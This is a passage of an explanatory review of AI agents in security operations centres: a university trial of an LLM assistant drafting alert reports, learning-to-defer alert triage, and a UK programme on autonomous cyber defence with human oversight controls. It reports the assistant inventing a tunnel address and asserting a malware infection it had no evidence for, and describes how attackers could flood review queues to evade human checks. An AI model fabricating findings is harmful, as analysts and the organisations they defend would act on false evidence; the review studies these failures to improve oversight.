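This freedom has a drawback for the team, because two analysts can give the Companion the same alert and get different investigations. The Companion's logs recorded which prompt each run used, but only the researchers could read the logs, to protect the analysts' privacy, so a manager could not have used them to trace a bad report to someone's personal prompt.

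### Evidence that can be checked at a glance

At first, the Companion described its lookup results only in words. The descriptions were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. Analysts normally attached screenshots from each tool to their reports, but the Companion's drafts had none. From 28 May, whenever the Companion looked something up, an automated browser opened the same page and took a screenshot for the draft.

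Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105.

Banstola and colleagues also measured draft reuse, which scores how closely the wording of the analyst's final report matches the Companion's draft, ignoring word order. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it names the same machines and addresses. Median reuse was 50.0% before the screenshots and 96.7% after them, but a median of three tickets means little, and the researchers don't treat the comparison as controlled.

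The growth in use is more persuasive, though it may have had other causes. Analysts ran almost none of the SOC's tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four weeks on record, which extend into August. By then they had more practice with it, and on 17 July the researchers had added a default prompt with a better report layout. Use also rose and fell depending on when the few analysts who liked the tool were on shift.

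Screenshots should help because a language model can invent the result of a lookup, and the invented sentence looks just like a true one. The Companion's model produced only text, so it couldn't fake a picture of a web page. Instead of running the query again, an analyst can glance at the screenshot to confirm that the reputation service flagged the address.

A genuine screenshot can still support a false conclusion. One alert flagged a Windows computer for contacting a website that shows visitors their IP address. Some data-stealing programs use such sites, so the alert linked to an example of such a program. The Companion looked up the example and wrote its report as though that program were on the computer, even though it had found no sign of the program there. A screenshot of the lookup would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the computer was infected.

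### Accepting the findings but not the verdict

Every draft contained an account of the evidence, a verdict and a recommendation, which could be to do nothing. Analysts treated these parts differently.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Content, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

On the other 34 tickets, the analyst deleted the action the Companion proposed and recommended none. Median draft reuse on these tickets was still 94.2%, against 97.2% where the analyst kept the recommendation. Part of the reason is that the score gives full marks when one text contains every word of the other, so an analyst can cut "isolate this computer" from a long report and reverse its practical effect while barely changing the score.

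The next table compares the verdicts. Some of its entries follow by subtraction from the totals that Banstola and colleagues give.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less serious. In the seven cases where the Companion labelled activity malicious and the analyst labelled it benign, the researchers found only one clear error by the Companion, over the data-stealing program, and regarded the other six as judgement calls. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The Companion labelled the traffic malicious because of the pattern, and the analyst labelled it benign because nothing had got through. Analysts could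 settle that disagreement by stating in the prompt whether a failed attack counts as malicious.

The top row is harder to interpret. Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. The Companion may have been right every time, or analysts may have trusted its reassurance too much, as they did in Bono's trial. No independent analyst reworked the university's tickets, so the figures can't separate the two explanations.

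### The fact that settled the tunnel alerts

Of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, 15 were tunnel alerts. The analysts had no better evidence about these connections than the Companion did. They knew the base rate, meaning how often a tunnel on this network turns out to be an attack. Bayes' rule shows why that matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{attack})}{P(E\mid \text{harmless})}$$

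Here $E$ is the evidence about one tunnel, and the first fraction on the right is the base rate as odds. Suppose the tunnel opened in the middle of the night, and an attacker's tunnel is four times as likely as an ordinary user's to open then. If students on the campus network open 99 tunnels for every one that an attacker opens, the odds of an attack are 1/99 × 4, a probability of about 4%. On an office network where half of all tunnels belong to attackers, the odds are 1 × 4, a probability of 80%. The same evidence justifies closing the ticket on the campus network and raising the alarm on the office network. The Companion didn't know which kind of network it was on, so "uncertain" was a reasonable verdict.

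An analyst's base rate can also be wrong. Even proof that all 15 tunnels were harmless would be consistent with an attack rate as high as 18%. The analysts had presumably seen many more tunnels, but closing those as benign did not confirm that they were harmless.

On all 26 of these tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of doubt. Anyone who later reads one of the closed tickets will see a firm verdict of "benign" and will not know that the evidence alone was inconclusive.

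### Analysts rarely corrected the agent in conversation

The researchers expected analysts to correct the Companion by talking to it, but analysts sent it another message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Most often they wanted raw evidence (six tickets) or a different format or length (five). They supplied local knowledge on only three. Usually they waited for the draft and then either used it or wrote their own report.

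One of the messages with local knowledge said that "everything ending in" the university's domain name "is not malicious". This is as risky as the overbroad lesson about Contoso, because it covers university machines that an attacker has taken over. In a shared prompt, it could have led the Companion to dismiss attacks from inside the network on any ticket.

Another message exposed an error that the analyst might easily have missed. The analyst asked where the Companion had found a suspicious tunnel address, which appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The Companion had made up an address that fitted the usual four-word pattern. The researchers recorded no other fabrications, but others could have gone unnoticed if they looked equally plausible and nobody asked.

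Analysts kept none of the draft's text on four of the 17 tickets where they intervened, compared with six of the other 91. They also restarted 14 tickets from scratch, nine of them under a different prompt. Median reuse was lower on the restarted tickets than on the rest (91.2% against 97.0%). Analysts probably intervened when the case was difficult or the draft was already poor, so these figures do not mean that intervening made the drafts worse.

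Analysts fixed most problems in the final report, so the Companion never received those corrections. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such corrections to train the model. Analysts would revise an agent's output as part of their normal work, and a researcher working in the SOC would remove exchanges that contained factual errors or bad reasoning before the revised versions became training examples.

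This would save analysts from writing prompts, but an edit doesn't show why the analyst made it. A model trained on the 26 tunnel and other tickets where analysts deleted its expressions of doubt might learn to sound certain when it should have learned a fact about the network. The researcher's review would have to catch such cases. When analysts write a prompt, they at least have to state the rule, and colleagues can read it.

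### Did rewriting the prompt build trust?

The main evidence that shaping the Companion made analysts trust it is a comparison of draft reuse under different prompts.

| System prompt | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default, written by the researchers | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

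Analysts reused much more of the drafts that their own prompts had produced. The researchers then changed only the report layout in the default, and this revised version closed about 86% of the gap by either the median or the mean. The estimate is rough because it is based on 15 tickets from the last two weeks of July. It suggests that most of the gain may have come from formatting drafts the way analysts wanted, which a SOC could do by fixing the shared template.

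Some analysts put their own investigation routines into their prompts. Banstola and colleagues keep the prompts secret because an attacker could learn from them what the SOC checks and where it stops checking. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the personal prompts changed the investigation and how many changed only the report.

Differences between people could also produce the gap. Suppose one analyst reuses 98% of every draft and another reuses 70%, whatever the prompt. If the first writes a personal prompt and the second keeps the default, the results will look like those in the table even though the prompts made no difference. This is a serious possibility because three people supplied most of the tickets, and the study does not break down reuse by both analyst and prompt. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and which prompt to use, so they may have used their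 own prompts for familiar alerts. The causation may also run the other way, because someone who already trusts an agent has more reason to spend time improving its instructions.

Reuse is a poor measure of trust. It shows that an analyst was willing to file the Companion's words, and the verdict table shows how often analysts did so while rejecting its judgement. Reuse also does not show whether analysts' trust matched the Companion's accuracy, because a prompt that made wrong drafts more convincing would raise reuse too.

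A SOC could test whether personal prompts improve calibration by randomly assigning tickets to the original default, the revised default or the analyst's own prompt. Experts who had not seen the drafts would work the same tickets independently. If personal prompts do improve calibration, analysts should accept more of the correct verdicts without accepting more of the wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the prompts have only made them less critical.

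The claim that shaping the agent improved productivity has a similar weakness. The three main users said that the Companion saved them time, and the researchers estimate the saving at 30% to 50%. One user closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated about 15 minutes by hand. Another took a median of 9.9 minutes and estimated 10 to 20. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes and estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger, but nobody timed the manual work. The study also doesn't report times for each type of prompt, so any saving may not have come from the analysts' changes.

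### What practitioners elsewhere say

The university researchers thought their results eased the worry that analysts will trust an agent too much, but practitioners elsewhere remain worried. The 25 people interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* came from 17 organisations and considered five risks of using language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. A few people admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One SOC manager predicted that people would find that the tool works, skip one review because it is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

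The university study was too short to rule this out. It followed experienced analysts, who had reason to be careful because the tool was unapproved. Near the end, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The tool may simply have been good, or the analyst may have been starting to form the habit the manager described. The researchers expect that official approval could change how much analysts trust the tool.

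Most of the practitioners wanted a model to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The Companion worked roughly this way, calling 70 tickets uncertain or malicious while analysts closed only 37 that way. Analysts who downgrade about half of an agent's warnings may come to expect the next one to be harmless. Supplying the missing facts about the network would reduce that risk more than asking analysts to stay alert.

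Missing local knowledge was a common complaint in the interviews too. One practitioner's model kept reporting the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. Nearly all the interviewees suggested letting the model search an organisation's own documents, but only one had done it. Many intended to use language models anyway because they feared falling behind competitors and attackers. A SOC that adopts a model for this reason may over-rely on it without giving it the local knowledge that would make it more reliable.

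A SOC at a multinational company did add local knowledge to one of its tools, and analysts used the tool more afterwards. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months that researchers spent there building tools with the analysts. This one turned requests in ordinary language into database queries. The first version relied mainly on examples from the security vendor's website, and analysts complained that its queries were poor and interrupted their work. Analysts used it more after the SOC's director told them to contribute examples from their own cases. These examples went into a shared store, so each one helped every analyst, whereas a personal prompt at the university helped only its author. But the researchers had also added a separate box for pasting in logs, at the analysts'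 request, and they did not measure how much each change helped.

Analysts can also adopt a tool unevenly when nobody adapts it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, over ten months. Forty-one percent of their conversations were one-off exchanges, and only some of the analysts kept using GPT-4 regularly. They often wanted help understanding or writing a command, which requires less trust than letting a model investigate an alert.

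The multinational and university studies share some researchers, so they don't independently confirm each other. In both, the people who built the tools worked beside the analysts, answered questions and made changes on request. At the university they also helped analysts learn to write their own prompts. A SOC that buys an agent with an editable prompt doesn't get that help, so its analysts may never change the default prompt.

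## An alert system that learns when to ask an analyst

Analysts at the university chose which alerts to give the Companion. In a method called learning to defer, the software examines every alert first and learns which ones to hand to a person. Such an agent gets most of its feedback by asking for it, so its rule for when to ask also limits what it can learn.

### When a question is worth its cost

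The agent should keep an alert if its own expected loss is no greater than the analyst's expected loss plus the cost of asking:

$$L\,p_{\text{agent}} \le L\,p_{\text{analyst}} + k$$

Each $p$ is the probability of error on this kind of alert, $L$ is the penalty for an error and $k$ is the penalty for a review. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for using the expert in the same form, as a penalty for errors plus a constant.

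Suppose that for one class of alerts the agent errs 12% of the time and the analyst 5%. Each error creates 100 minutes of work for the SOC, and each review takes 6 minutes. The SOC then spends an average of 12 minutes per alert if the agent decides alone and 5 + 6 = 11 if it defers to the analyst, so the agent should ask. When the queue is long, each review also delays the alerts behind it. If we count that delay as 2 more minutes per review, the total for deferring rises to 13 and the agent should decide alone. The break-even point is 7 minutes per review, including the delay. A real SOC would also weight missed attacks and false alarms differently.

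The idea grew out of work by Chow in 1970 on programs that may decline to answer. In that work and what followed, declining carries a fixed penalty, so the program answers whenever its confidence is high enough. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the fixed penalty with one that depends on how likely the expert is to be wrong. If asking carries no penalty of its own, the rule defers a case when the program's best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. Low confidence is therefore not enough reason for an agent to ask about a tunnel, for example, because the analyst might also be guessing.

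Mozannar and Sontag also train the program and its deferral rule together. Suppose most alerts are of a kind that analysts judge perfectly but a simple program cannot learn, and the program could learn the rest well. A program trained by itself is fitted to both kinds and may end up poor at both. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the first kind to analysts and learn the second. In a SOC, this only works if analysts have time to judge most of the alerts.

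### Five priorities and a simulated analyst

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, designed a system whose deferral rule changes with the analyst's answers. It handles an alert in four steps:

1. Four classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples, together give the alert one of five priorities: critical, high, medium, low or normal. Normal means harmless.
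2. The software looks for the same alert in a repository of those that an analyst has already reviewed. If it finds a match, it applies the analyst's priority and goes no further.
3. Otherwise, a reinforcement-learning agent either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers the alert to the analyst. The agent's information includes the classifiers' priority and how closely the alert resembles reviewed alerts at each level.
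4. If the agent defers, the analyst confirms or changes the priority. The software adds the alert to the repository and gives the agent a reward.

The analyst's feedback consists only of a priority, without a reason. A fixed formula turns it into a reward:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent deferred, and the analyst changed the priority to critical | +9 |
| The same, to high | +7 |
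| The same, to medium | +5 |
| The same, to low | +3 |
| The same, to normal | +1 |
| The agent deferred, and the analyst confirmed the priority | −5 |
| The agent did not defer | 0 |

These numbers determine how often the agent asks. Leaving aside effects on later rewards, deferring a possibly critical alert has a positive expected reward only if the classifiers have more than a 5/14 (about 36%) chance of being wrong. At the 12% error rate in the earlier example, the average reward for deferring would be 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 5 = −3.3, so the agent would keep the alert even if every error hid a critical attack. Jalalvand and colleagues did not tune the numbers, and a SOC would need to set them to match its own costs.

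They tested the system on UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, two public collections of network traffic with labelled attacks. The test simulated 12 weeks with an average of 400 alerts an hour and one analyst on duty around the clock. The analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one.

The analyst was simulated. Whenever the agent deferred an alert, the software looked up the correct priority in the data and returned it as the analyst's answer.

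The comparison systems included the classifiers alone and a fixed rule that deferred an alert whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

| Critical alerts given the right priority | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixed rule, on alerts it processed | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Learning agent, on alerts it processed | 97.7% | 100% |

The improvement on UNSW-NB15 is real, since the agent processed nearly all the critical alerts, but its practical value is small. In the published error counts, the classifiers gave 1,344 critical alerts the wrong priority, but they marked all but ten of those as high, which a SOC would investigate quickly anyway. The classifiers also never confused attacks with normal traffic, although separating the two is the hardest part of triage in most SOCs.

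The agent's deferrals on this data fell from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 an hour in the last 500, which is the 37% reduction in the paper's abstract. That figure compares the agent with its own earlier behaviour. The fixed rule produced far fewer questions than the agent did.

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 is more misleading because it covers only the alerts that the agent processed. The analyst's time ran out so often that these were only 10% of all alerts and 348 of the 553 critical ones. The other 205 critical alerts kept the priority that the classifiers had given them. Jalalvand and colleagues assume that the classifiers were right about 62.4% of those, the same rate as overall. That would put the whole system's accuracy on critical alerts at 86%.

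The whole system's accuracy on critical alerts was probably much lower. The classifiers' overall accuracy of 62.4% means that they got about 208 of the 553 critical alerts wrong, which is close to the 205 that the agent never reached. In the published error count for this data, the classifiers marked every critical alert they misjudged as normal. The software sorts each hour's alerts by the classifiers' priority before the agent considers them, so alerts marked normal come last, and the agent can't defer the ones it never reaches. The 205 alerts it missed were therefore probably almost all classifier errors. If so, the whole system was right about roughly 348 of the 553 critical alerts, or 63%, which is hardly better than the classifiers alone.

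### What a perfect analyst hides

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated the analyst because this kind of training needs so many answers. On UNSW-NB15, the agent deferred to the analyst an average of 14 times an hour, or about 28,000 times in 12 weeks. They acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes, especially under heavy load. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* places the study in the lowest of its three tiers of evidence, partly because the feedback was simulated.

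The formula rewards the agent when the analyst disagrees with the classifiers, which is the same as rewarding it for finding errors only if the analyst is always right. Suppose the classifiers are correct about a group of alerts, but an overworked analyst wrongly raises 40% of them to critical. Each deferral then gives an average reward of 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 5 = +0.6, so the agent learns to send that analyst more of the alerts that the analyst gets wrong.

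Such errors persist because a stored answer in the repository overrides the classifiers on every matching alert, and the design has no way to revise it. Seeing the classifiers' priority first might also influence a real analyst, as the agent's verdicts influenced analysts in Bono's trial, but it could not influence the simulated one.

### Labels, preferences and rewards

A label gives the right answer for one case, such as "benign" for a tunnel alert. In 2016, MIT and the company PatternEx built AI2, an early system based on analysts' labels. In *AI 2*, Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues describe a daily loop in which one model finds the most unusual events, an analyst labels each one as normal or as a type of attack, and a second model learns from the labels. The two models then together choose the next events for the analyst to label.

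The evaluation of AI2 used 3.6 billion lines of logs from an online platform. In the twelfth week, when the analyst could review at most 200 events a day, AI2 detected 86.8% of attacks, while searching for unusual events alone detected 7.9%. The average improvement over all 12 weeks was smaller, at 3.41 times. Any attack that nobody had reported was counted as legitimate activity, so the true detection rates may be lower.

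Analysts' labels can teach a model about attacks that look ordinary. In an example from MIT slides (2020), an analyst tagged ten events that were malicious but not unusual, and a model trained on them found 27 more in older data. Labelling is slow, according to the slides, because only experts can do it and a day's work may yield just 10 or 20 examples of attacks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) presents a system that learns from analysts' triage decisions in order to automate them.

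AI2 shows the analyst a fixed number of suspicious events, whether or not the analyst would judge them better than the software would. A system that learns to defer instead looks for the cases where the analyst's judgement would make the most difference.

A preference between two alerts is often easier to give than a label, since an analyst may know which of two alerts is more urgent before knowing whether either is an attack. The usual way to learn from preferences is to give each option a score $R$ and assume that a person chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability

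$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)} + e^{R(b)}}$$

Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If analysts put an alert from the payroll server ahead of one from a student's laptop nine times out of ten, the server's score ends up about 2.2 points higher, because $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The agent can then use the scores as rewards. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities. Preferences can therefore put a queue in order, but they don't show where an analyst can stop reading. To find that cutoff, analysts would also have to compare reviewing an alert with leaving it alone.

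A reward carries less information than a label. An agent that receives −5 can learn that its choice turned out badly, but not what would have been better. In Jalalvand and colleagues' system, the analyst provides a label and the formula turns it into a reward. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* describes the system as learning its rewards from analysts' preferences, but the analysts never compare two options.

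None of these signals shows how often the analyst is wrong. To learn that, Mozannar and Sontag's method needs both the correct answer and the expert's answer for each training case. A SOC that stores only the verdict an analyst gives when closing an alert has to assume that verdict is correct. An interface could instead store the analyst's verdict and the eventual outcome in separate fields, so that the agent can learn which kinds of alerts analysts misjudge.

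### Disagreement and late answers

Analysts differ in skill, so the best rule for asking depends on who is on duty. In the earlier example, deferring to an analyst who errs on 9% of these alerts would take 9 + 6 = 15 minutes, so the agent should keep alerts that it would send to a more accurate colleague. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) summarises a method that distributes cases among several experts according to their estimated error rates and workload limits. But sending the hardest alerts to the best analysts gives the others less practice with them.

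Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts review an alert before it enters the repository, or having experts audit the entries. In the example, two reviews would take 12 minutes, so a second opinion on a single alert is not worthwhile. It can be worthwhile if the software will reuse the answer. A wrong entry applied to 50 later alerts loses 5,000 minutes, so a 6-minute second review that lowers the chance of a wrong entry by just one percentage point saves 50 minutes on average.

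Adding reviewers does not help when the dispute is about what a label means, as with the blocked attacks at the university, because a vote would settle each ticket without giving the model the reason. Other cases may be too hard for both the analyst and the agent. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework with a further stage for these cases, in which people and software work together.

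An analyst may answer within minutes, but evidence that the answer was wrong may take weeks to appear, for instance when a stolen password turns up in a later attack. By then, the agent may have reused the wrong answer many times. The SOC should treat stored verdicts as provisional and record which later decisions relied on them, so that correcting a verdict can reopen all of those decisions.

### Asking a busy analyst

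An agent that gets answers only on deferred alerts has the same problem of unseen errors as Microsoft's email agent. A long queue makes this worse, since the agent asks less and waits longer for each answer. Saketos and colleagues treat the two problems together. In their model, a language model answers each query and reports a confidence level, and the software either accepts the answer or sends the query to a queue for human experts. The cost at each step is

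$$c = c_{\text{hold}}B + c_{\text{exp}}A + c_{e}(1-A)(1-Y)$$

where $B$ is the number of queries already waiting, $A$ is 1 if the software defers and 0 if it accepts, and $Y$ is 1 if the language model's answer is right. The three constants are the costs of keeping a query waiting, of a review and of a wrong answer. The best rule defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review plus all the future waiting that one more query would cause.

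In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each step of waiting. A query arrived at every step, but the experts had only a 35% chance of finishing a review in that time. The rule for the last step follows from these numbers. With an empty queue, the software should defer any answer less than 69% likely to be right. With four queries waiting, the threshold falls to 35%, so the software should accept many answers it would otherwise have deferred.

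To apply the rule, the software has to know how often the language model is right at each confidence level. It learns this from completed reviews and uses a deliberately low estimate:

$$\underline{h} = \min\{\,q \le \hat h : n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \ln T + \ln\ln T\,\}$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $n$ is the number of completed reviews at that confidence level, $\hat h$ is the share in which the language model was right, and $T$ is the total number of steps. The function kl measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ would explain the observed share. When $T$ is 100,000 and the model was right in 18 of 20 reviews, the software assumes an accuracy of only 34%, so it keeps asking when the queue is short. After 900 correct answers in 1,000 reviews, it assumes 84%. Jiang and colleagues used the same principle when they added an uncertainty term to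 an email's estimated danger.

Saketos and colleagues tested the method with two small language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical questions. They measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed, and compared each method's losses with those of a rule that knew the true accuracies from the start. A less cautious version of their method had the smallest extra loss in all six combinations of model and question set. Treating confidence as accuracy worked fairly well in mathematics. On the medical questions, where agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy, its extra loss was 20 to 65 times that of the less cautious version. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time.

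One lesson that should carry over to security is that a SOC should check an agent's stated confidence against reviewed cases before using it to decide what analysts see. The experiments did not involve security alerts, and they assumed that experts always answer correctly. They also drew every query from a fixed mix, whereas attackers change their methods. An agent that was right 84% of the time at a given confidence level last month may be less accurate at that level today, so a SOC would have to give older reviews less weight.

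An attacker could also exploit a rule that has the software ask analysts less often when they are busy. Fourteen alerts that took 3.5 minutes each, the review time Jalalvand and colleagues assumed for high-priority alerts, would use up their analyst's 48 minutes. The software would then handle alerts from a real attack in the same hour without the analyst's review. A SOC could reserve part of each hour for alerts about its most important servers, however long the queue, and limit how much review time alerts from any one source can take. It should also account for the harm caused by delay during an attack, which a fixed penalty for waiting leaves out.

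## The UK programme on self-defending military networks

A system that learns when to ask an analyst for help needs an analyst to be available, but a warship or drone under attack may have nobody on board trained in cyber defence. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a UK Ministry of Defence agency, therefore funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) to research agents that could defend military systems and restore them after an attack. The programme's stated aspiration, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, was "Full Auto" cyber defence. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, explained that this was because the programme expected attacks on military systems to become too fast and too numerous for people to handle alone within 10 to 15 years.

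The programme had two tracks, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, was responsible for the agents, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, handled the simulators and testing. Frazer-Nash awarded more than 100 research tasks, worth over £20 million, to companies and universities.

Many of the agents were trained with reinforcement learning. The companies BMT and ADSP trained several agents to defend a simulated version of the system that controls a ship's machinery. Together, the agents did better than a single agent and took on different roles without instruction, such as containing or removing an infection. BMT later installed trained agents on Dstl's replica of a Royal Navy system, which Frazer-Nash believes was a world first for military industrial controls. Another agent, from the company Exalens, gives "first aid" to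 equipment in the field. It either contains an attack itself or recommends an action to an operator who is not a security expert, and leaves the full repair until later. Exalens tested it on a small robot and then on a Dstl drone.

ARCD ended in March 2025. Frazer-Nash's newsletter describes it as a four-year project, but the company's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) dates the funding from March 2022, about three years before it ended. Dstl then gave Frazer-Nash a two-year contract called Autonomous Defensive Cyber, according to the company's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025). The new project is meant to turn ARCD's research into operational tools, and focuses on helping human users, or future teams of people and AI, understand what is happening on a network. This is a more modest aim than Full Auto. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence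 agency, also plans a national defence capability that would use autonomous agents within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

### A console with several modes of autonomy

Tulpa, one of Frazer-Nash's suppliers, studied how people should work with the agents. It held more than ten interviews with military stakeholders and built a simulated console for managing agents at different levels of autonomy. The plan was for users to configure an agent, monitor its performance, correct its behaviour while it ran, shut it down and review what it had done. Tulpa would use their reactions to draw up a roadmap to Full Auto.

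In May 2025, Frazer-Nash reported that military users had evaluated the prototypes to explore how different autonomy modes could build trust and encourage adoption. The public summary does not give the modes, the number of participants or the findings, and no fuller account has been found. The modes may have been the usual human in the loop, human on the loop and full autonomy.

A mode that encourages users to adopt an agent may not help them judge when to trust it. Users who are comfortable with an agent could be slower to stop it when it is wrong, so an evaluation would have to include wrong actions and count how many of them the users caught. QinetiQ, writing a week earlier, listed human-agent teaming among areas that needed more work before anyone deployed such agents.

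Frazer-Nash's newsletter calls one of the console's functions "online behaviour correction" but does not explain how it worked. Such a function is difficult to build for an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why a trained policy does not take instructions

An operator cannot directly add an instruction such as "don't isolate the navigation computer while the ship is moving" to a reinforcement-learning policy. In CAGE 2, the simulated company network, the policy receives 52 numbers that describe the machines and returns a probability for each of 145 actions. It calculates these probabilities with a neural network, which multiplies and combines the inputs using numbers called weights. A small neural network with two intermediate layers of 64 units has about 17,000 adjustable numbers.

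None of the agent's weights individually represents the navigation computer or isolation. The probability of isolating one machine depends on thousands of weights, most of which also affect other actions. An engineer who changed a few by hand to prevent one mistake would probably change the agent's behaviour in unrelated situations.

ARCD also tried language models, which accept instructions. In one of Tulpa's experiments, a team of language-model agents averaged −125.4 when defending a simulated network, compared with −273 for a reinforcement-learning agent (scores closer to zero are better). But Frazer-Nash reports that the language models often chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions, which limits their use where mistakes are dangerous. An operator can explain a mistake to a language-model agent but can't be sure it will follow the explanation. To correct a reinforcement-learning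 agent, the operator has to influence its policy from outside or have someone retrain it.

### Forbidding an action

The quickest adjustment is to remove an action from the agent's choices, which researchers call action masking. The software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m(a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b m(b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

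Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the trained policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $m(a)$ is 0 if the operator has forbidden the action and 1 otherwise. The sum in the denominator runs over all actions.

Suppose the policy gives isolating a server a probability of 0.6, restoring it 0.3 and monitoring it 0.1. If the operator forbids isolation, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.4. Dividing each by 0.4 raises restoring to 0.75 and monitoring to 0.25. The ban takes effect immediately and is certain to hold, as long as the software applies it to every way the agent could isolate the server.

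The agent may still behave badly, because it learned the value of restoring a server when it could also isolate it. Suppose the attacker holds a neighbouring machine and breaks back into the server one step after each restoration. On the CAGE 2 scale, the agent loses one point for each restoration and one point for each step the attacker controls the server. If the agent can isolate the server from the neighbour first, restoring it prevents a one-point loss on every later step. If isolation is forbidden, each restoration prevents only a single one-point loss, which the penalty for restoring cancels out, so the agent gains nothing and keeps interrupting the service. The masked policy still chooses to restore three times in four, because the formula does not re-estimate the value of restoring when isolation is unavailable.

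The scaling also hides how much the ban has disrupted the policy. If the original probabilities were 0.98 for isolating, 0.015 for restoring and 0.005 for monitoring, the masked policy would again be 0.75 and 0.25. But the agent would almost never have restored the server in training, so it would have had little chance to learn whether restoring was better than monitoring. An interface could warn the operator by showing the share of probability that the ban removed, which is 60% in the earlier example and 98% in this one.

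Training with the ban in place some of the time produces a better policy. The policy's inputs have to include the list of forbidden actions, or the agent cannot account for whether isolation will be available on the next step. If an operator might forbid any of ten actions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, so developers would have to concentrate on those that operators are likely to want. BMT found considerable benefits from action masking in its ship simulator, but that doesn't show how an agent performs under a ban first imposed after deployment.

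Exalens's first-aid agent was the first in ARCD to apply "rules of engagement", the military term for limits on the use of force. Frazer-Nash says these rules adjust the agent's choice of action, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended. Attackers can exploit such limits. If they discover that the agent may never isolate the navigation computer, for example, they will be safest hiding there.

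### Switching between trained policies

An operator who wants a different balance of priorities may need a different policy rather than a ban. Roke, another supplier, trained agents in an adapted version of CAGE 2 both to keep attackers out and to keep services running for ordinary users. The training produced a set of policies that approximate the Pareto front. A policy is on this front if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other.

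The scores below are invented. A fourth policy scoring 60 and 70 would not belong in the set, because the balanced policy scores higher on both goals.

| Policy | Keeping attackers out | Keeping services running |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 50 |
| Balanced | 75 | 75 |
| Light | 50 | 90 |

If $w$ is the weight that the operator gives to keeping attackers out, the software can pick the policy with the highest value of

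$$w \times \text{security score} + (1-w)\times \text{service score}$$

At $w = 0.7$, the strict policy scores 78 and the balanced policy 75, so the agent runs the strict one. At $w = 0.2$, the light policy scores highest, at 82. The balanced policy scores highest between 0.375 and 0.625, so an operator who moves the slider from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't change which policy the agent runs. The interface should therefore name the policy that is running and describe what it will do differently.

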